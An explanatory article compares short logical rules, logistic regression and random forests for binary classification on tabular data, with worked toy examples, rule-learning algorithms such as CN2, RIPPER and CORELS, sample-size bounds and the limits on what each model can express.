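# Logical rules versus random forests and logistic regression on tabular data

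## What do a logical rule, a logistic regression and a random forest each produce?

In tabular data, each row is a case, such as a patient or a loan, and each column is an attribute of the cases, such as age or income. People often want to know the value of one column before they can observe it, such as whether a tumour is benign or whether a borrower will repay. This column is called the label. When the label has only two possible values, predicting it from the other columns is called binary classification, and anything that makes the prediction is a classifier.

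Logistic regression and random forests are two of the most common classifiers for tables. A logistic regression adds up weighted evidence. A random forest takes the vote of many decision trees, often hundreds. Random forests and the related gradient-boosted trees are usual benchmarks for accuracy on such data. A short logical rule, such as "benign if A is low, or if B and C are both low", can do the same job, and a person can apply it in a few seconds without a computer. Readers may worry that such a small rule is wrong much more often.

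### Eight loans

An invented table of eight past loans is enough to show all three.

| Applicant | Steady income | Savings | Guarantor | Repaid (label) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 6 | yes | no | no | no |
| 7 | no | yes | no | no |
| 8 | no | no | no | no |

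Five of the eight borrowers repaid, so predicting "repaid" for every borrower would be right on 62.5% of the rows. A classifier's accuracy is the share of rows it labels correctly, and the majority baseline is the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. On some data this baseline is hard to beat. In *Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation*, Dash, Günlük and Wei (2018) ran several rule-learning programs and a random forest on 15 public datasets. On a table of liver patients, two of the programs returned an empty rule, which has no conditions and gives everybody the same label. Its accuracy was 71.5%, against 69.8% for the forest.

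An accuracy figure also depends on which rows go into it. A method's score on its training rows, the rows it learns from, can be worthless. *Cross-validation*, a page in the guide to the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, gives the example of a model that memorises the labels, which would score perfectly on those rows but predict nothing useful about new cases. Researchers therefore hold back some rows for testing. On a small table, the score can depend heavily on which rows are held back, so researchers often use cross-validation. In the ten-fold version, they cut the table into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, repeat this until each part has been tested once, and average the ten scores. Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable classifiers for tabular data via feature selection and discretization*, did this on 11 of their 12 datasets. The twelfth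 had fewer than 100 rows, so they tested on one row at a time and trained on the rest.

### The rule

For the loans, one rule that works is:

*repaid if guarantor, or if steady income and savings.*

A literal is a yes/no condition on one attribute, such as "guarantor", or the negation of one, such as "no savings". Literals joined by "and" make a term, and a rule that joins terms by "or" is in disjunctive normal form (DNF). Cutting a numeric column at a value turns it into a yes/no condition. In an example from Dash and colleagues, a borrower counts as high-risk with fewer than five accounts, or with at least seven accounts and more than $1,000 of debt. This DNF rule has two terms and three literals.

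Suppose a ninth applicant has a guarantor but neither a steady income nor savings. The rule predicts "repaid" solely because the first term is true. A prediction of "not repaid" takes slightly more explaining, because every term has to be false. Applicant 6, for example, has neither a guarantor nor savings. *Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) counts a family of classifiers as interpretable only if a small, fixed number of attributes is enough to explain every "yes" and every "no". The loan rule does well by that standard, since two facts are always enough to explain a refusal. A rule with ten terms that share no attributes would need ten facts to explain a refusal.

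A rule list is similar to a DNF rule, but its if-then rules are ordered, and the first that applies decides. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives an example that a program learned from Florida criminal-justice data by searching for the best balance of few errors and few rules. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20; otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences; otherwise, if the person has more than three priors. In all other cases it predicts no arrest. The textbook chapter *Decision Rules* explains that a default rule like this last one guarantees that every case gets an answer. A reader can take the terms of a DNF rule one at a time because they have no order, but anyone reading the third line of a rule list has to remember that the first two did not apply. Dash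 and colleagues cite a user study that measured this extra effort.

### The weighted sum

A logistic regression gives its user a list of numbers, one weight per attribute plus a starting value called the intercept. Writing *p* for the probability that the label is "yes", and setting each *x* to 1 if the applicant has the attribute and 0 if not, the model is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₃

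The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds, and its logarithm is the log-odds. A fit to the eight loans gives

log-odds of repaying = −2.2 + 1.4 (steady income) + 1.4 (savings) + 3.5 (guarantor).

For the ninth applicant the sum is −2.2 + 3.5 = 1.3. The odds are then e^1.3, or about 3.7 to 1, and the probability is 3.7 / 4.7, about 79%. With the usual cutoff at 50%, the prediction is again "repaid". Unlike the rule, the regression also gives a degree of confidence, which some scores other than accuracy take into account. The weights can be interpreted too, though not very intuitively. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* explains that raising an attribute by one unit multiplies the odds by e to the power of its weight, if the other attributes stay the same. A guarantor multiplies the odds of repayment by about 33, and a steady income multiplies them by about 4.

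If a guarantor counts for two points and income and savings for one each, everyone in the table with two or more points repaid and nobody with fewer did. (A yes/no function like this, a weighted sum with a cutoff, is called a linear threshold function.) When a weighted sum separates the two groups completely, the weights in a plain logistic regression grow without limit, because larger weights always make its correct predictions more confident and so improve the fit. Molnar's chapter calls this complete separation and notes that a simple rule that separates the classes makes machine learning unnecessary. The standard fix is to penalise large weights. The figures above come from a fit that adds 0.05 times the sum of the three squared weights to the log-loss, the measure of misfit that plain logistic regression minimises. A stronger penalty would give smaller weights, so the figures partly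 reflect the analyst's choice.

### The vote of trees

A decision tree is a flow chart of yes/no splits that ends in a label. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) defines a forest as a collection of such trees, each grown with some randomness and each with one vote. In the version Breiman tested, the program draws a new sample of rows with replacement for every tree, so some rows repeat and about a third are left out. At each split it considers only a few randomly chosen attributes.

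Here are two trees that could come out of the loan table:

- If there is a guarantor, predict "repaid". If there is none, predict "repaid" for applicants with savings and "not repaid" for the others.
- If there is no steady income, predict "not repaid". If there is one, predict "repaid" for applicants with savings and "not repaid" for the others.

The first tree's sample happened to omit applicant 7, who had savings and nothing else, and the second's omitted applicants 3, 4 and 5. A third tree is like the first but uses income in place of savings, and its sample omitted applicant 6. The first and third trees predict "repaid" for the ninth applicant and the second predicts "not repaid", so the forest predicts "repaid" by two votes to one.

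None of these trees is right about all eight borrowers, but their vote is, which is why a forest grows many trees. Breiman proved that a forest's error rate cannot exceed ρ(1 − *s*²) / *s*², where *s* is the average margin by which the vote for the right label exceeds the vote for the wrong one, and ρ measures how strongly the trees' votes are correlated. A forest is therefore accurate when its trees are accurate and make different mistakes. The bound is loose, but his experiments support the same conclusion. On a diabetes dataset, the individual trees were wrong about 33.1% of the time and the forest 24.2%.

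Breiman's random forest counts the trees' votes, while the scikit-learn version described in *Ensemble methods* averages the probabilities that the trees give. Gradient boosting instead grows small trees one after another, fits each to correct the errors of those before it, and adds up the results. XGBoost is a popular program that does this.

A single tree can be rewritten as a DNF rule, as Cooper and colleagues show. Each path that ends in "repaid" becomes one term, so the first tree above reads "guarantor, or no guarantor and savings". Large ensembles are harder to read. According to *Globally Interpretable Classifiers via Boolean Formulas with Dynamic Propositions* (2024), those from random forests and XGBoost contain at least tens of trees and sometimes thousands. The toy forest has only three, so a patient reader can work through all the cases and find that it labels every possible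 applicant exactly as the one-line rule does. The regression at its 50% cutoff also gives the same labels. Models can therefore make identical decisions and differ only in how easily a reader can see what those decisions are. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) give another example in *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers*, where they write a single concept, the common hollyhock, as a DNF rule, a rule list, a tree, a forest and a small neural network.

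### Two meanings of "exact"

Suppose the ninth applicant takes the loan and does not repay it. All three models were wrong, but anyone can fully explain the rule's mistake, because the rule requires only a guarantor. People call a rule "exact" to mean either that its reasoning can be stated in full or that its predictions are correct, and here the rule is exact only in the first sense.

In the first sense, a rule is an exact description of the classifier because it is the classifier, so a person who has read it knows how every possible case will be classified. Rudin writes that such a model gives explanations that are "faithful to what the model actually computes". A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate a forest's predictions, and one that agrees with the forest on 90% of cases misdescribes it on the other 10%. Rudin argues that if the surrogate agreed everywhere, nobody would need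 the forest.

In the second sense, a rule is exact if it is never wrong about the world. Data mining researchers use the word this way. In *Combining Clustering techniques and Formal Concept Analysis to characterize Interestingness Measures* (2010), an exact rule is one with a confidence of 1, meaning that every row that meets its conditions also shows its conclusion. "Error-free" is a better word for this property because it keeps the two senses apart. Similarly, *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) distinguishes fidelity, or how well one model imitates another, from accuracy on unseen cases.

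A logical rule can classify every training row correctly by including a separate term for each "yes" row, unless two rows with identical features have different labels. Classifying test rows correctly is harder. From a breast cancer dataset, Jaakkola and colleagues obtained the rule "benign if *p*₁ is false, or if *p*₂ and *p*₃ are both false", where the three conditions concern the uniformity of cell size, the bare nuclei and the bland chromatin in a sample. This rule is the entire classifier, so it shows exactly how each prediction is made. Its accuracy on the test rows was 94.1%, so it misjudged about one tumour in seventeen. Dash and colleagues, however, report 100% accuracy in cross-validation for rules that identify poisonous mushrooms and winning tic-tac-toe boards.

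### Why anyone wants to read a classifier

Someone who can read a classifier can check it against common sense. Audemard and colleagues give the example of a lender who expects that a higher income should never turn an approval into a refusal, other things being equal. The loan rule meets this expectation because "steady income" never appears in it with a "no" in front. Reading a classifier can also expose a fault in time to correct it. Rudin describes a neural network for X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicates the type of machine and not the patient's condition. Readability also helps people contest decisions made about them. COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of the surveys will contain an error, and a prisoner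 who cannot see the formula would struggle to show that the error mattered. European and Californian law both refer to a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but the owners of a model may prefer to keep it secret. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) try to ease this conflict with explanations that are faithful but reveal as little as possible. The DNF format does not guarantee any of these benefits. The loan rule is easy to check because it has only three literals, but Audemard and colleagues prove that no efficient general method exists for checks like the one on income when DNF rules can be any length (unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe). Such a method does exist for single decision trees.

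## How is a short rule learned from a table?

A person can find the loan rule by looking at eight rows, but finding a rule in a table with thousands of rows and dozens of columns takes a program. One of the simplest methods produced the breast cancer rule. Jaakkola and colleagues turn every column into yes/no conditions, choose a few of these conditions, and count how often each combination of answers goes with the label "yes".

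### Counting combinations

Suppose a table has 100 rows, a yes/no label and two yes/no attributes, *p* and *q*. The rows fall into four groups.

| *p* | *q* | Rows | Label "yes" | Label "no" | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 30 | 27 | 3 | yes |
| yes | no | 20 | 12 | 8 | yes |
| no | yes | 25 | 5 | 20 | no |
| no | no | 25 | 2 | 23 | no |

The program gives each group its majority label. No classifier that uses only *p* and *q* can do better on these rows, because it has to give the same answer to everyone in a group. The unavoidable errors are the minorities, 3 + 8 + 5 + 2 = 18, so the best possible accuracy is 82%. The program then writes one term for each "yes" group and joins the terms with "or":

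*(p and q) or (p and not q).*

Here *q* makes no difference, so the rule simplifies to "*p*".

The program counts in one pass through the rows, keeping two counters per group, one for all its rows and one for its "yes" rows. A tie counts as "yes". A combination that never occurs in the data gets "no" because no term covers it. In the loan table, each of the eight combinations of income, savings and guarantor occurs once, so the program would write five terms with three literals each. Simplifying these terms reduces the fifteen literals to the three in the loan rule.

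The full method wraps this count in a procedure for choosing the attributes:

1. Set aside a random 30% of the training rows as validation rows, for comparing candidate rules.
2. Cut each numeric column at its median, so that values above the median become "yes" and the others "no". Replace each column of categories with one yes/no column per category.
3. Score each yes/no column by how strongly it is related to the label, using three standard statistical tests. For each test, take the best column, then the best two, and so on up to ten.
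4. For each of these sets, count the combinations in the other 70% of the rows and write the rule. For each number of attributes, keep the rule with the best validation accuracy.
5. Find the best validation accuracy of all, and choose the smallest number of attributes that comes within one percentage point of it.
6. With those attributes, recompute the medians and the rule on all the training rows, and simplify the result.

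In the 100-row example, the best rule is "*p*" with either one attribute or two, so the validation accuracies are equal and step 5 keeps the single attribute.

On eight of the 12 datasets, the final rules used fewer than four attributes on average. One rule, with a single condition, predicts that a bank's customer will accept an offer if the previous marketing campaign succeeded with that customer. The rules for electricity prices used 7.5 attributes on average, and one has more than a dozen terms. Jaakkola and colleagues report running times on a laptop from 2 seconds for 155 hepatitis patients to 45 minutes for 423,680 rows of forest cover data. Tuning XGBoost on the forest data took about two and a half hours.

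The simplification in step 6 uses only logic, so it can miss redundancies that depend on what the columns mean. For example, several terms in a rule about road accidents require both that the casualty's sex has code 1 and that it does not have code 0. The second condition is redundant because nobody has both codes, but the program treats the two columns as unrelated.

### Why the attributes must be few

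With *k* yes/no attributes there are 2^*k* combinations, and a rule can give each one either label, so there are 2^(2^*k*) possible functions. Two attributes give 16 functions, three give 256, and ten give 2^1024, a number with 309 digits. With so many functions, one will fit almost any table, including the patterns that are there by chance.

*Short Boolean Formulas as Explanations in Practice* (Jaakkola, Janhunen and colleagues, 2023) calculates how much small groups understate a rule's error. If the label within a group is a coin toss, no rule can be right more than half the time. But if the table has two rows from this group, the majority label will be wrong on only 25% of them on average. With four rows, the figure is 31%. Ten yes/no attributes have 1,024 combinations, so in a table of 1,000 rows most groups would be this small or empty.

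How many rows are enough? A standard argument starts with Hoeffding's inequality, a result about averages of random samples. For any one function, the chance that its error rate on *n* random rows differs from its true error rate by more than *e*/2 is at most 2 exp(−*ne*²/2). With *H* functions, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most *H* times as large. Keeping that chance below *d* requires

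*n* ≥ (2/*e*²) ln(2*H*/*d*).

If every function's error on the table is within *e*/2 of its true error, the function with the lowest error on the table has a true error at most *e* higher than the best function's. This is because its error on the table may be up to *e*/2 too low, and the best function's may be up to *e*/2 too high.

For a margin of *e* = 0.05 and a failure chance of *d* = 0.01, this formula gives about 8,700 rows for three attributes and 572,000 for ten. The row count grows with the logarithm of the number of functions, and that logarithm doubles with each added attribute.

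Jaakkola and colleagues prove a bound of their own, which looks at the combinations one by one. The group with *p* but not *q* in the 100-row table shows the idea. Twelve of its 20 rows are "yes", but if the true share were 45%, a sample of 20 would still show a tie or a "yes" majority about 41% of the time. The mistake would be cheap, however. It would cost 10 percentage points of accuracy on a fifth of the cases, or 2 points overall. Their theorem therefore covers only combinations where the wrong label would cost at least ε. It guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the program labels all of these correctly if

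*n* ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2^(*k*+1)/δ).

For three attributes, with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is about 5,900 rows. A corollary bounds the total loss by dividing the margin equally among the 2^*k* combinations. With three attributes, each combination gets an eighth of the margin, so the bound requires 8² = 64 times as many rows, or about 377,700.

The paper mistakenly gives this last figure as 18,887, the result of dividing by 0.05 instead of 0.05². The error appears in both the preprint and the version published in the workshop proceedings of October 2024. Jaakkola and colleagues note that three of their datasets have more than 18,887 rows, and infer that any three-attribute rule learned from these is close to the best one for its attributes. With the correct figure, only the forest table is large enough to support this conclusion. It still holds for the other two under the standard bound, which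 requires only 8,700 rows. But the rules for electricity prices used seven or eight attributes. Seven attributes would need about 75,000 rows under the standard bound, and that table has 38,474.

Both bounds also assume somebody chose the attributes before looking at the data. If a program can pick any three of the forest table's 54 yes/no columns, it has 24,804 sets to choose from, and the standard bound rises from 8,700 rows to about 16,800.

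These are worst-case guarantees, and most real tables are far too small for them. The 2023 paper by Jaakkola and colleagues gives a milder estimate. On average, the best rule's training error is lower than the best achievable error by at most half the square root of 2^*k*/*n*, for *k* attributes and *n* rows. With 1,000 rows, that is 4.5 percentage points for three attributes but over 50 points for ten, which is too large to be useful. The method itself relies on the validation rows to protect against overfitting. In all 12 experiments, validation accuracy stopped improving or began to fall well before ten attributes.

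### Attributes that matter only together

The weakest part of the procedure is probably step 3, which scores the columns one at a time. Imagine a hallway light with a switch at each end, which is on when exactly one switch is up. If all four positions are equally common, the light is on half the time when the first switch is up and half the time when it is down. The same is true of the second switch. Each column on its own tells us nothing about the light, so all three tests would give it a score near zero, and the program would prefer any column with a faint connection to the label. Yet the two switches together determine the answer completely. If someone handed the program these two columns, the count would find an error-free rule at once:

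*(first up and second not up) or (second up and first not up).*

Scoring columns separately can also waste places, because two columns that carry nearly the same information both score well even though the second adds little to the first. The two codes for the casualty's sex may be an example.

Jaakkola and colleagues deliberately used ready-made tests to show that their results do not depend on careful selection. Another way of choosing columns could replace step 3 without changing the rest. Checking every pair is feasible for a moderate number of columns, but 54 columns contain about 24 billion sets of ten, which is too many to check.

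### Adding one rule at a time

Older methods search for one good if-then rule without first choosing which attributes to use. They remove the rows that rule covers, then repeat the search on the remaining rows. This strategy is greedy because it takes the best next step regardless of how that step affects later ones.

A well-known example is CN2, which Clark and Niblett designed for noisy data (*The CN2 Induction Algorithm*, 1989). It starts with an empty condition, which covers every row, and adds tests such as "*p*" or "not *q*". In their experiments it used a beam search, keeping the 15 best partial conditions at each stage and extending each of them in every possible way. CN2 scores a condition by the entropy of the labels it covers, which for two labels is 0 if all the labels are the same and 1 if they are evenly split. The condition must also pass a significance test, which checks that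 the labels it covers differ from the mix in the whole table by more than chance would plausibly produce. When no condition passes, CN2 stops and adds a default rule that predicts the most common label in the training data.

On the 100-row table, "neither *p* nor *q*" has the lowest entropy, 0.40, since 23 of its 25 rows are "no". It becomes the first rule. Once those rows are gone, the best condition is "*p* and *q*", with 27 "yes" rows out of 30. Among the 45 rows left, the only condition that would predict "yes" is *p*, with 12 out of 20. That is too close to chance to pass at the 99% level, the strictest setting that Clark and Niblett tried. The default is "no", because 54 of the 100 labels are "no". The resulting list is:

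*if neither p nor q, then no; otherwise, if p and q, then yes; otherwise no.*

It makes 22 errors, four more than the rule "*p*", and is longer. Each step was sensible, but taking the purest groups first left a mixed group that the default got wrong.

The significance test can still keep a rule-learning method from fitting noise. Clark and Niblett compared CN2 with AQR, their version of an older method that adds conditions until it fits the training rows as closely as it can. On breast cancer recurrence data, AQR's rules contained 208 tests on average, while CN2's contained 4 with the significance test at the 99% level. Both were about as accurate on new patients as always predicting the majority class. Almost nothing in the columns predicted recurrence, so AQR's rules mostly described noise.

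Each step of CN2 takes time proportional to the number of rows, but the program was slow on the computers of its day, taking 15 minutes on 148 lymphography patients. *Fast Effective Rule Induction* (Cohen, 1995) introduced RIPPER, which is built for much larger tables. Earlier programs grew a whole set of overfitted rules before pruning it. Cohen explains that on noisy data this could take time proportional to the fourth power of the number of rows, so doubling the table would multiply the time by 16. RIPPER builds on a method that prunes each rule as soon as it is complete, so it never grows the overfitted set.

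The University of South Florida lecture slides *RIPPER* describe a program that starts with rules for the rarest class, using two thirds of the rows to grow a rule and the other third to decide which of its conditions to cut. Cohen's European patent application, *Rule induction on large noisy data sets* (1997), adds a stopping condition based on description length, roughly the number of bits needed to write down the rules. RIPPER then improves the finished rules and looks for new ones to cover any remaining rows, repeating this for a fixed number of rounds. The running time grows almost in proportion to the number of rows, and Cohen reports that the program could handle noisy tables with hundreds of thousands of rows.

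Neither program can tell its user how much better another short list would have been.

### Proving that a rule list is the best

The Florida rule list for predicting arrests came from CORELS, a program that can answer this question. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give every rule list a score:

*R* = (share of training rows misclassified) + λ × (number of rules, not counting the default).

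The algorithm chooses the set of rules with the lowest score. Each rule adds a penalty λ to the score, so if λ is 0.01, a new rule has to correct more than 1% of the rows to be worth including.

CORELS finds the list with the lowest score and proves that no other list scores lower. With 1,000 candidate conditions and up to ten rules, there are about 10^30 lists, too many to try one by one. CORELS instead builds lists from the top down and uses branch and bound to discard many at a time. The first rules in a list fix the prediction for every row they cover, so later rules cannot correct a mistake on those rows. The mistakes so far, plus λ for each rule so far, are therefore a lower limit on the score of every list that begins with those rules. If that limit is no lower than the score of the best complete list found so far, CORELS discards every list that begins that way.

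With λ = 0.01 on the 100-row table, the list "if *p*, then yes; otherwise no" scores 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.19. A list that begins "if *q*, then yes" has already misclassified 23 rows and used one rule, so it cannot score below 0.24 whatever rules follow. Since that is worse than 0.19, CORELS would skip every continuation of that list.

Several other facts allow more pruning:

- If a list already has a limit within λ of the best score, adding even one more rule cannot help.
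- In an optimal list, each rule must correctly classify at least a share λ of all the rows. Otherwise, deleting it would improve the score.
- Two beginnings with the same conditions in a different order cover the same rows, so only the more accurate order needs to survive. For 1,000 conditions and ten rules, this alone cuts the number of cases by a factor of about 360,000.
- When rows have identical attributes but different labels, every list must get some of them wrong.

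Any list makes at least 18 errors because of the 18 minority rows in the table, so a list with at least one rule scores 0.19 or more. The empty list, which predicts "no" for everybody, scores 0.46. The program has therefore proved that no list can beat "if *p*, then yes; otherwise no", which scores 0.19.

How long the proof takes depends heavily on the penalty. For predicting whether New York police would find a weapon on a person they stopped, with 46 candidate conditions, Angelino and colleagues report:

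| Penalty λ | Rules in the best list | Time to find it | Time to find it and prove it optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.61 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6 to 10 | 56 seconds | 1,600 seconds |

Most of the time goes into proving that the list is the best one. Someone who only needs a good list could stop much earlier, but would not know whether it was the best.

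The certificate guarantees optimality only on the training rows, and only for the chosen penalty and the candidate conditions that the user supplied. For the Florida data, the researchers combined 13 yes/no features into about 122 conditions, each with at most two parts. They also divided the ages by hand, splitting the original under-25 group to get more detail about young people. CORELS could not have found a better cutoff outside these candidates. Because the candidates included pairs of features, though, it would not necessarily miss a pattern like the two light switches. With a penalty of λ = 0.005, the ten training samples of the cross-validation gave nearly the same rules, but smaller penalties gave longer lists that varied more.

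A rule list in which every rule predicts "yes" and the default is "no" is a DNF rule, because the order of the rules doesn't matter. The Florida list has this form. Angelino and colleagues point out that restricting CORELS to such lists would make it find optimal DNF rules.

### Searching by length

A fourth approach limits the length of the rule instead of the number of attributes. The 2023 paper by Jaakkola and colleagues defines the length of a formula as the number of attributes, "and"s, "or"s and "not"s in it, counting repetitions. For each limit, a program called a solver finds the formula with the fewest training errors. The researchers only describe, in a logical language, what counts as a formula and what counts as an error. The solver does the search, ruling out large groups of formulas by reasoning from the conflicts it encounters. If several formulas tie, it chooses the shortest.

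These formulas do not have to be in disjunctive normal form. For a German credit dataset, the solver found a formula of length 6:

*not (negative account balance and long loan) or management job.*

As a DNF rule, this becomes "no negative balance, or no long loan, or a management job". The solver scores whole formulas, so it can use attributes that do not look promising on their own. For the hallway light, "first up or second up" is already right three times out of four.

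As the permitted rule length grows, training errors keep falling, while errors on other rows level off or rise. In 2023 the researchers chose the length from plots of the test errors, which makes those errors look slightly better than they should. *Globally Interpretable Classifiers via Boolean Formulas with Dynamic Propositions* corrects this by using separate validation rows. The search stops when two consecutive lengths do worse on these rows than the best length so far. The program then searches again at the chosen length, using all the training rows.

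The same paper also tests the median cut. Discretization, which turns a number into a yes/no condition, loses information, and the median is a convenient cutoff but has no special connection to the label. In a table about university dropouts, the median student had passed five course units in the second semester, but the solver found that the useful cutoff was two. Its rules for this table were clearly more accurate when it could choose its own cutoffs.

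On several of the other six tables, the median did as well or slightly better, because choosing cutoffs freely makes overfitting easier. If three numeric columns can each take 1,000 values and the program may cut each one anywhere, the number of functions rises from 256 to about 256 billion, and the standard bound rises from 8,700 rows to about 25,000. Intervals, with a lower and an upper cutoff, are more flexible still. One interval rule predicts diabetes for people aged 25 to 60 with a glucose reading from 128 to 196. Applied literally, it predicts that a 50-year-old with a reading of 199 does not have diabetes. The upper limit probably reflects a few unusual patients in the training rows.

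Freer cutoffs usually also slow the search. The next table compares average times per cross-validation split. The counting method ran on a laptop and the formula-length searches on a computing cluster, with eight processor cores each.

| Dataset | Rows | Counting, median cuts | Length search, median cuts | Length search, free cutoffs | Length search, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | 155 | 2 seconds | 47 seconds | 2 minutes | 7 hours |
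| Heart disease | 303 | 11 seconds | 2 minutes | 64 minutes | 33 hours |
| Breast cancer | 683 | 13 seconds | 37 minutes | 68 minutes | 27 hours |
| German credit | 1,000 | 26 seconds | 41 hours | 55 hours | 29 hours |
| University dropouts | 4,424 | 86 seconds | 72 hours | 133 hours | 104 hours |

The times do not always rise from left to right, partly because a search with freer cutoffs may overfit sooner and so stop at a shorter length.

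The length-search times are only a rough guide. Jaakkola and colleagues also ran the length search in their paper on the counting method, using median cuts and a cluster with the same specifications. They report more than 24 hours per split for every dataset except breast cancer, which took about 12. The hepatitis search takes 47 seconds in one paper and more than a day in the other. Different stopping rules might explain some of the gap. The counting method is far faster on these tables by either paper's times. The drawback is that it fixes the attributes and cutoffs before it looks for a rule.

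## Which patterns can each model express briefly?

On the loan table, the rule, the regression and the forest always give the same prediction. The choice between them matters more for other patterns. Some can be written as a one-line logical rule but not as a weighted sum, and others fit on one line as a weighted sum but need hundreds of terms as a rule.

### Rules that a weighted sum can copy

Logistic regression with the usual 50% cutoff is a linear threshold function, because its probability reaches 50% exactly when the weighted sum reaches zero. Such a function works like a points score. It can express an "and" of five conditions by giving one point for each and requiring five points, or an "or" by requiring only one point. A negated condition, such as "no previous default", gives its point when the default is absent.

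A rule list also becomes a points score if each rule has only one condition. Suppose a lender uses this list:

*if guarantor, then yes; otherwise, if previous default, then no; otherwise, if steady income, then yes; otherwise no.*

A linear score can reproduce the list with weights of +8 for a guarantor, −4 for a previous default, +2 for a steady income and −1 for everyone, predicting "yes" when the total is positive. Each weight is larger in size than all the later ones combined, so the first rule that applies decides the sign. An applicant with a previous default and a steady income gets −4 + 2 − 1 = −3, which is a "no", as in the list.

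This works for a list of any length, but the weights double with every line, so a list of *k* lines has weights of the order of 2^*k* (Klivans and Servedio, *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms*). *Polynomial Threshold Functions for Decision Lists* (Podolskii and Proskurin, 2022) cites a proof by Beigel that some lists need exponentially large weights, however they are chosen. These are lists whose answers alternate between "yes" and "no". The smallest whole-number weights that work for such a list are the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, starting from the bottom line. The top line therefore needs at least 55 points in a ten-line list and 6,765 in a twenty-line list. A person can still follow the twenty-line list, but the score would be impractical.

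### Where adding up fails

The hallway light from the previous section, which is on when exactly one of two switches is up, is an example of exclusive-or. Suppose there were a points score for it, with *a* points when the first switch is up, *b* points when the second is up, and a cutoff of *t*. The four positions of the switches would require:

- neither up, light off: 0 < *t*
- only the first up, light on: *a* ≥ *t*
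- only the second up, light on: *b* ≥ *t*
- both up, light off: *a* + *b* < *t*

Adding the two "on" lines gives *a* + *b* ≥ 2*t*, which is more than *t* because *t* is positive. This contradicts the line for both switches up, so no such score exists.

A points score can get at most three of the four positions right. If the positions are equally common, logistic regression falls short of that. Log-loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and here it is lowest when both weights are zero, so the model gives every position a probability of 50%. An analyst can fix this by adding a third column, "both up", with a weight of −2. But the analyst has to know which pair of columns to combine, and a table with 54 columns has 1,431 pairs.

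The Florida rule list for predicting arrests has the same problem, because some of its rules have two conditions. Consider four people:

| Person | Prior offences | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 19 | none | arrest |
| Woman aged 22 | two | arrest |
| Man aged 22 | none | no arrest |
| Woman aged 19 | two | no arrest |

Suppose a score gives points for sex, age and number of priors. The man of 19 and the woman of 22 have the same sexes, ages and priors between them as the man of 22 and the woman of 19, so the two pairs have the same total, whatever the points are. Matching the three-line list would require both people in one pair to reach the cutoff and both people in the other to miss it. That is impossible when the totals are equal, so no such score can reproduce the list.

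Linear threshold functions make up a shrinking share of all possible functions as the number of yes/no attributes grows. With two attributes, 14 of the 16 possible functions are linear threshold functions, and the exceptions are exclusive-or and its opposite. With three attributes, 104 of the 256 are (about 41%). The share falls to 3% with four attributes and 0.002% with five. If real labels were functions drawn at random, logistic regression would be nearly useless on more than a few attributes.

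### Where a logical rule gets long

A points score can express "yes if at least three of these five warning signs are present" briefly, with one point per sign and a cutoff of three. A DNF rule needs a term for every set of three signs, which makes 10 terms and 30 literals.

No shorter DNF rule exists. Consider a patient with exactly three signs. Some term must be true for this patient, and that term must require all three signs. If it left one out, it would also be true for a patient with only the other two, who should get a "no". The term cannot require any other sign, because the patient has no others. So each set of three signs needs its own term. The same argument shows that "at least *m* of *n*" needs as many terms as there are ways to choose *m* things from *n*. For six of eleven, that is 462 terms with six literals each, while the points score still fits on one line.

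Comparing two numeric columns is difficult for a different reason. Suppose a label is "yes" when income, *x*₁, is greater than spending, *x*₂, and both are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1. A weighted sum with weights of 1 and −1 represents this exactly. A rule that cuts each column at fixed values can only draw horizontal and vertical lines, so it must approximate the diagonal boundary with a staircase.

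Cut each column into *t* equal intervals, which gives a grid of *t*² cells. Cells away from the diagonal contain only one label. The *t* cells on the diagonal are half "yes" and half "no", so whichever label the rule gives such a cell, half of it is wrong. Each cell contains 1/*t*² of the cases, so the total error is

*t* × (1/*t*²) × ½ = 1/(2*t*).

Cutting both columns at the median, as in the counting method of Jaakkola and colleagues, gives a *t* of 2 and an error of 25%. Ten intervals reduce the error to 5%. Fifty reduce it to 1%, but the rule then has 49 terms of the form "income at least 0.30 and spending below 0.30". Shifting the cuts in one column by half an interval halves the error for a given *t*, but the rule still has to double in length each time the error halves. The easiest solution is to add a column for income minus spending, which reduces the rule to a single literal, though,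 as with the switches, someone has to think of adding it.

### What trees and forests can express

A decision tree can easily represent exclusive-or because it is not limited to weighted sums. But like a DNF rule, it has trouble with counting and diagonals because, as Dietterich explains in *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning*, its splits divide the cases into rectangular regions. This table compares the smallest exact version of each pattern, except that the income comparison allows a 1% error for rules and trees that use the equal intervals above.

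| Pattern | DNF rule | Weighted sum | Single tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 10 terms | 5 equal weights | 20 leaves |
| Exactly one of two switches up | 2 terms | impossible | 4 leaves |
| An odd number of five switches up | 16 terms | impossible | 32 leaves |
| Income greater than spending | 49 terms | 2 weights | 99 leaves |

The odd-number pattern takes a long rule to express because flipping any one switch changes the answer. Every term must mention all five switches, so every "yes" position needs its own term.

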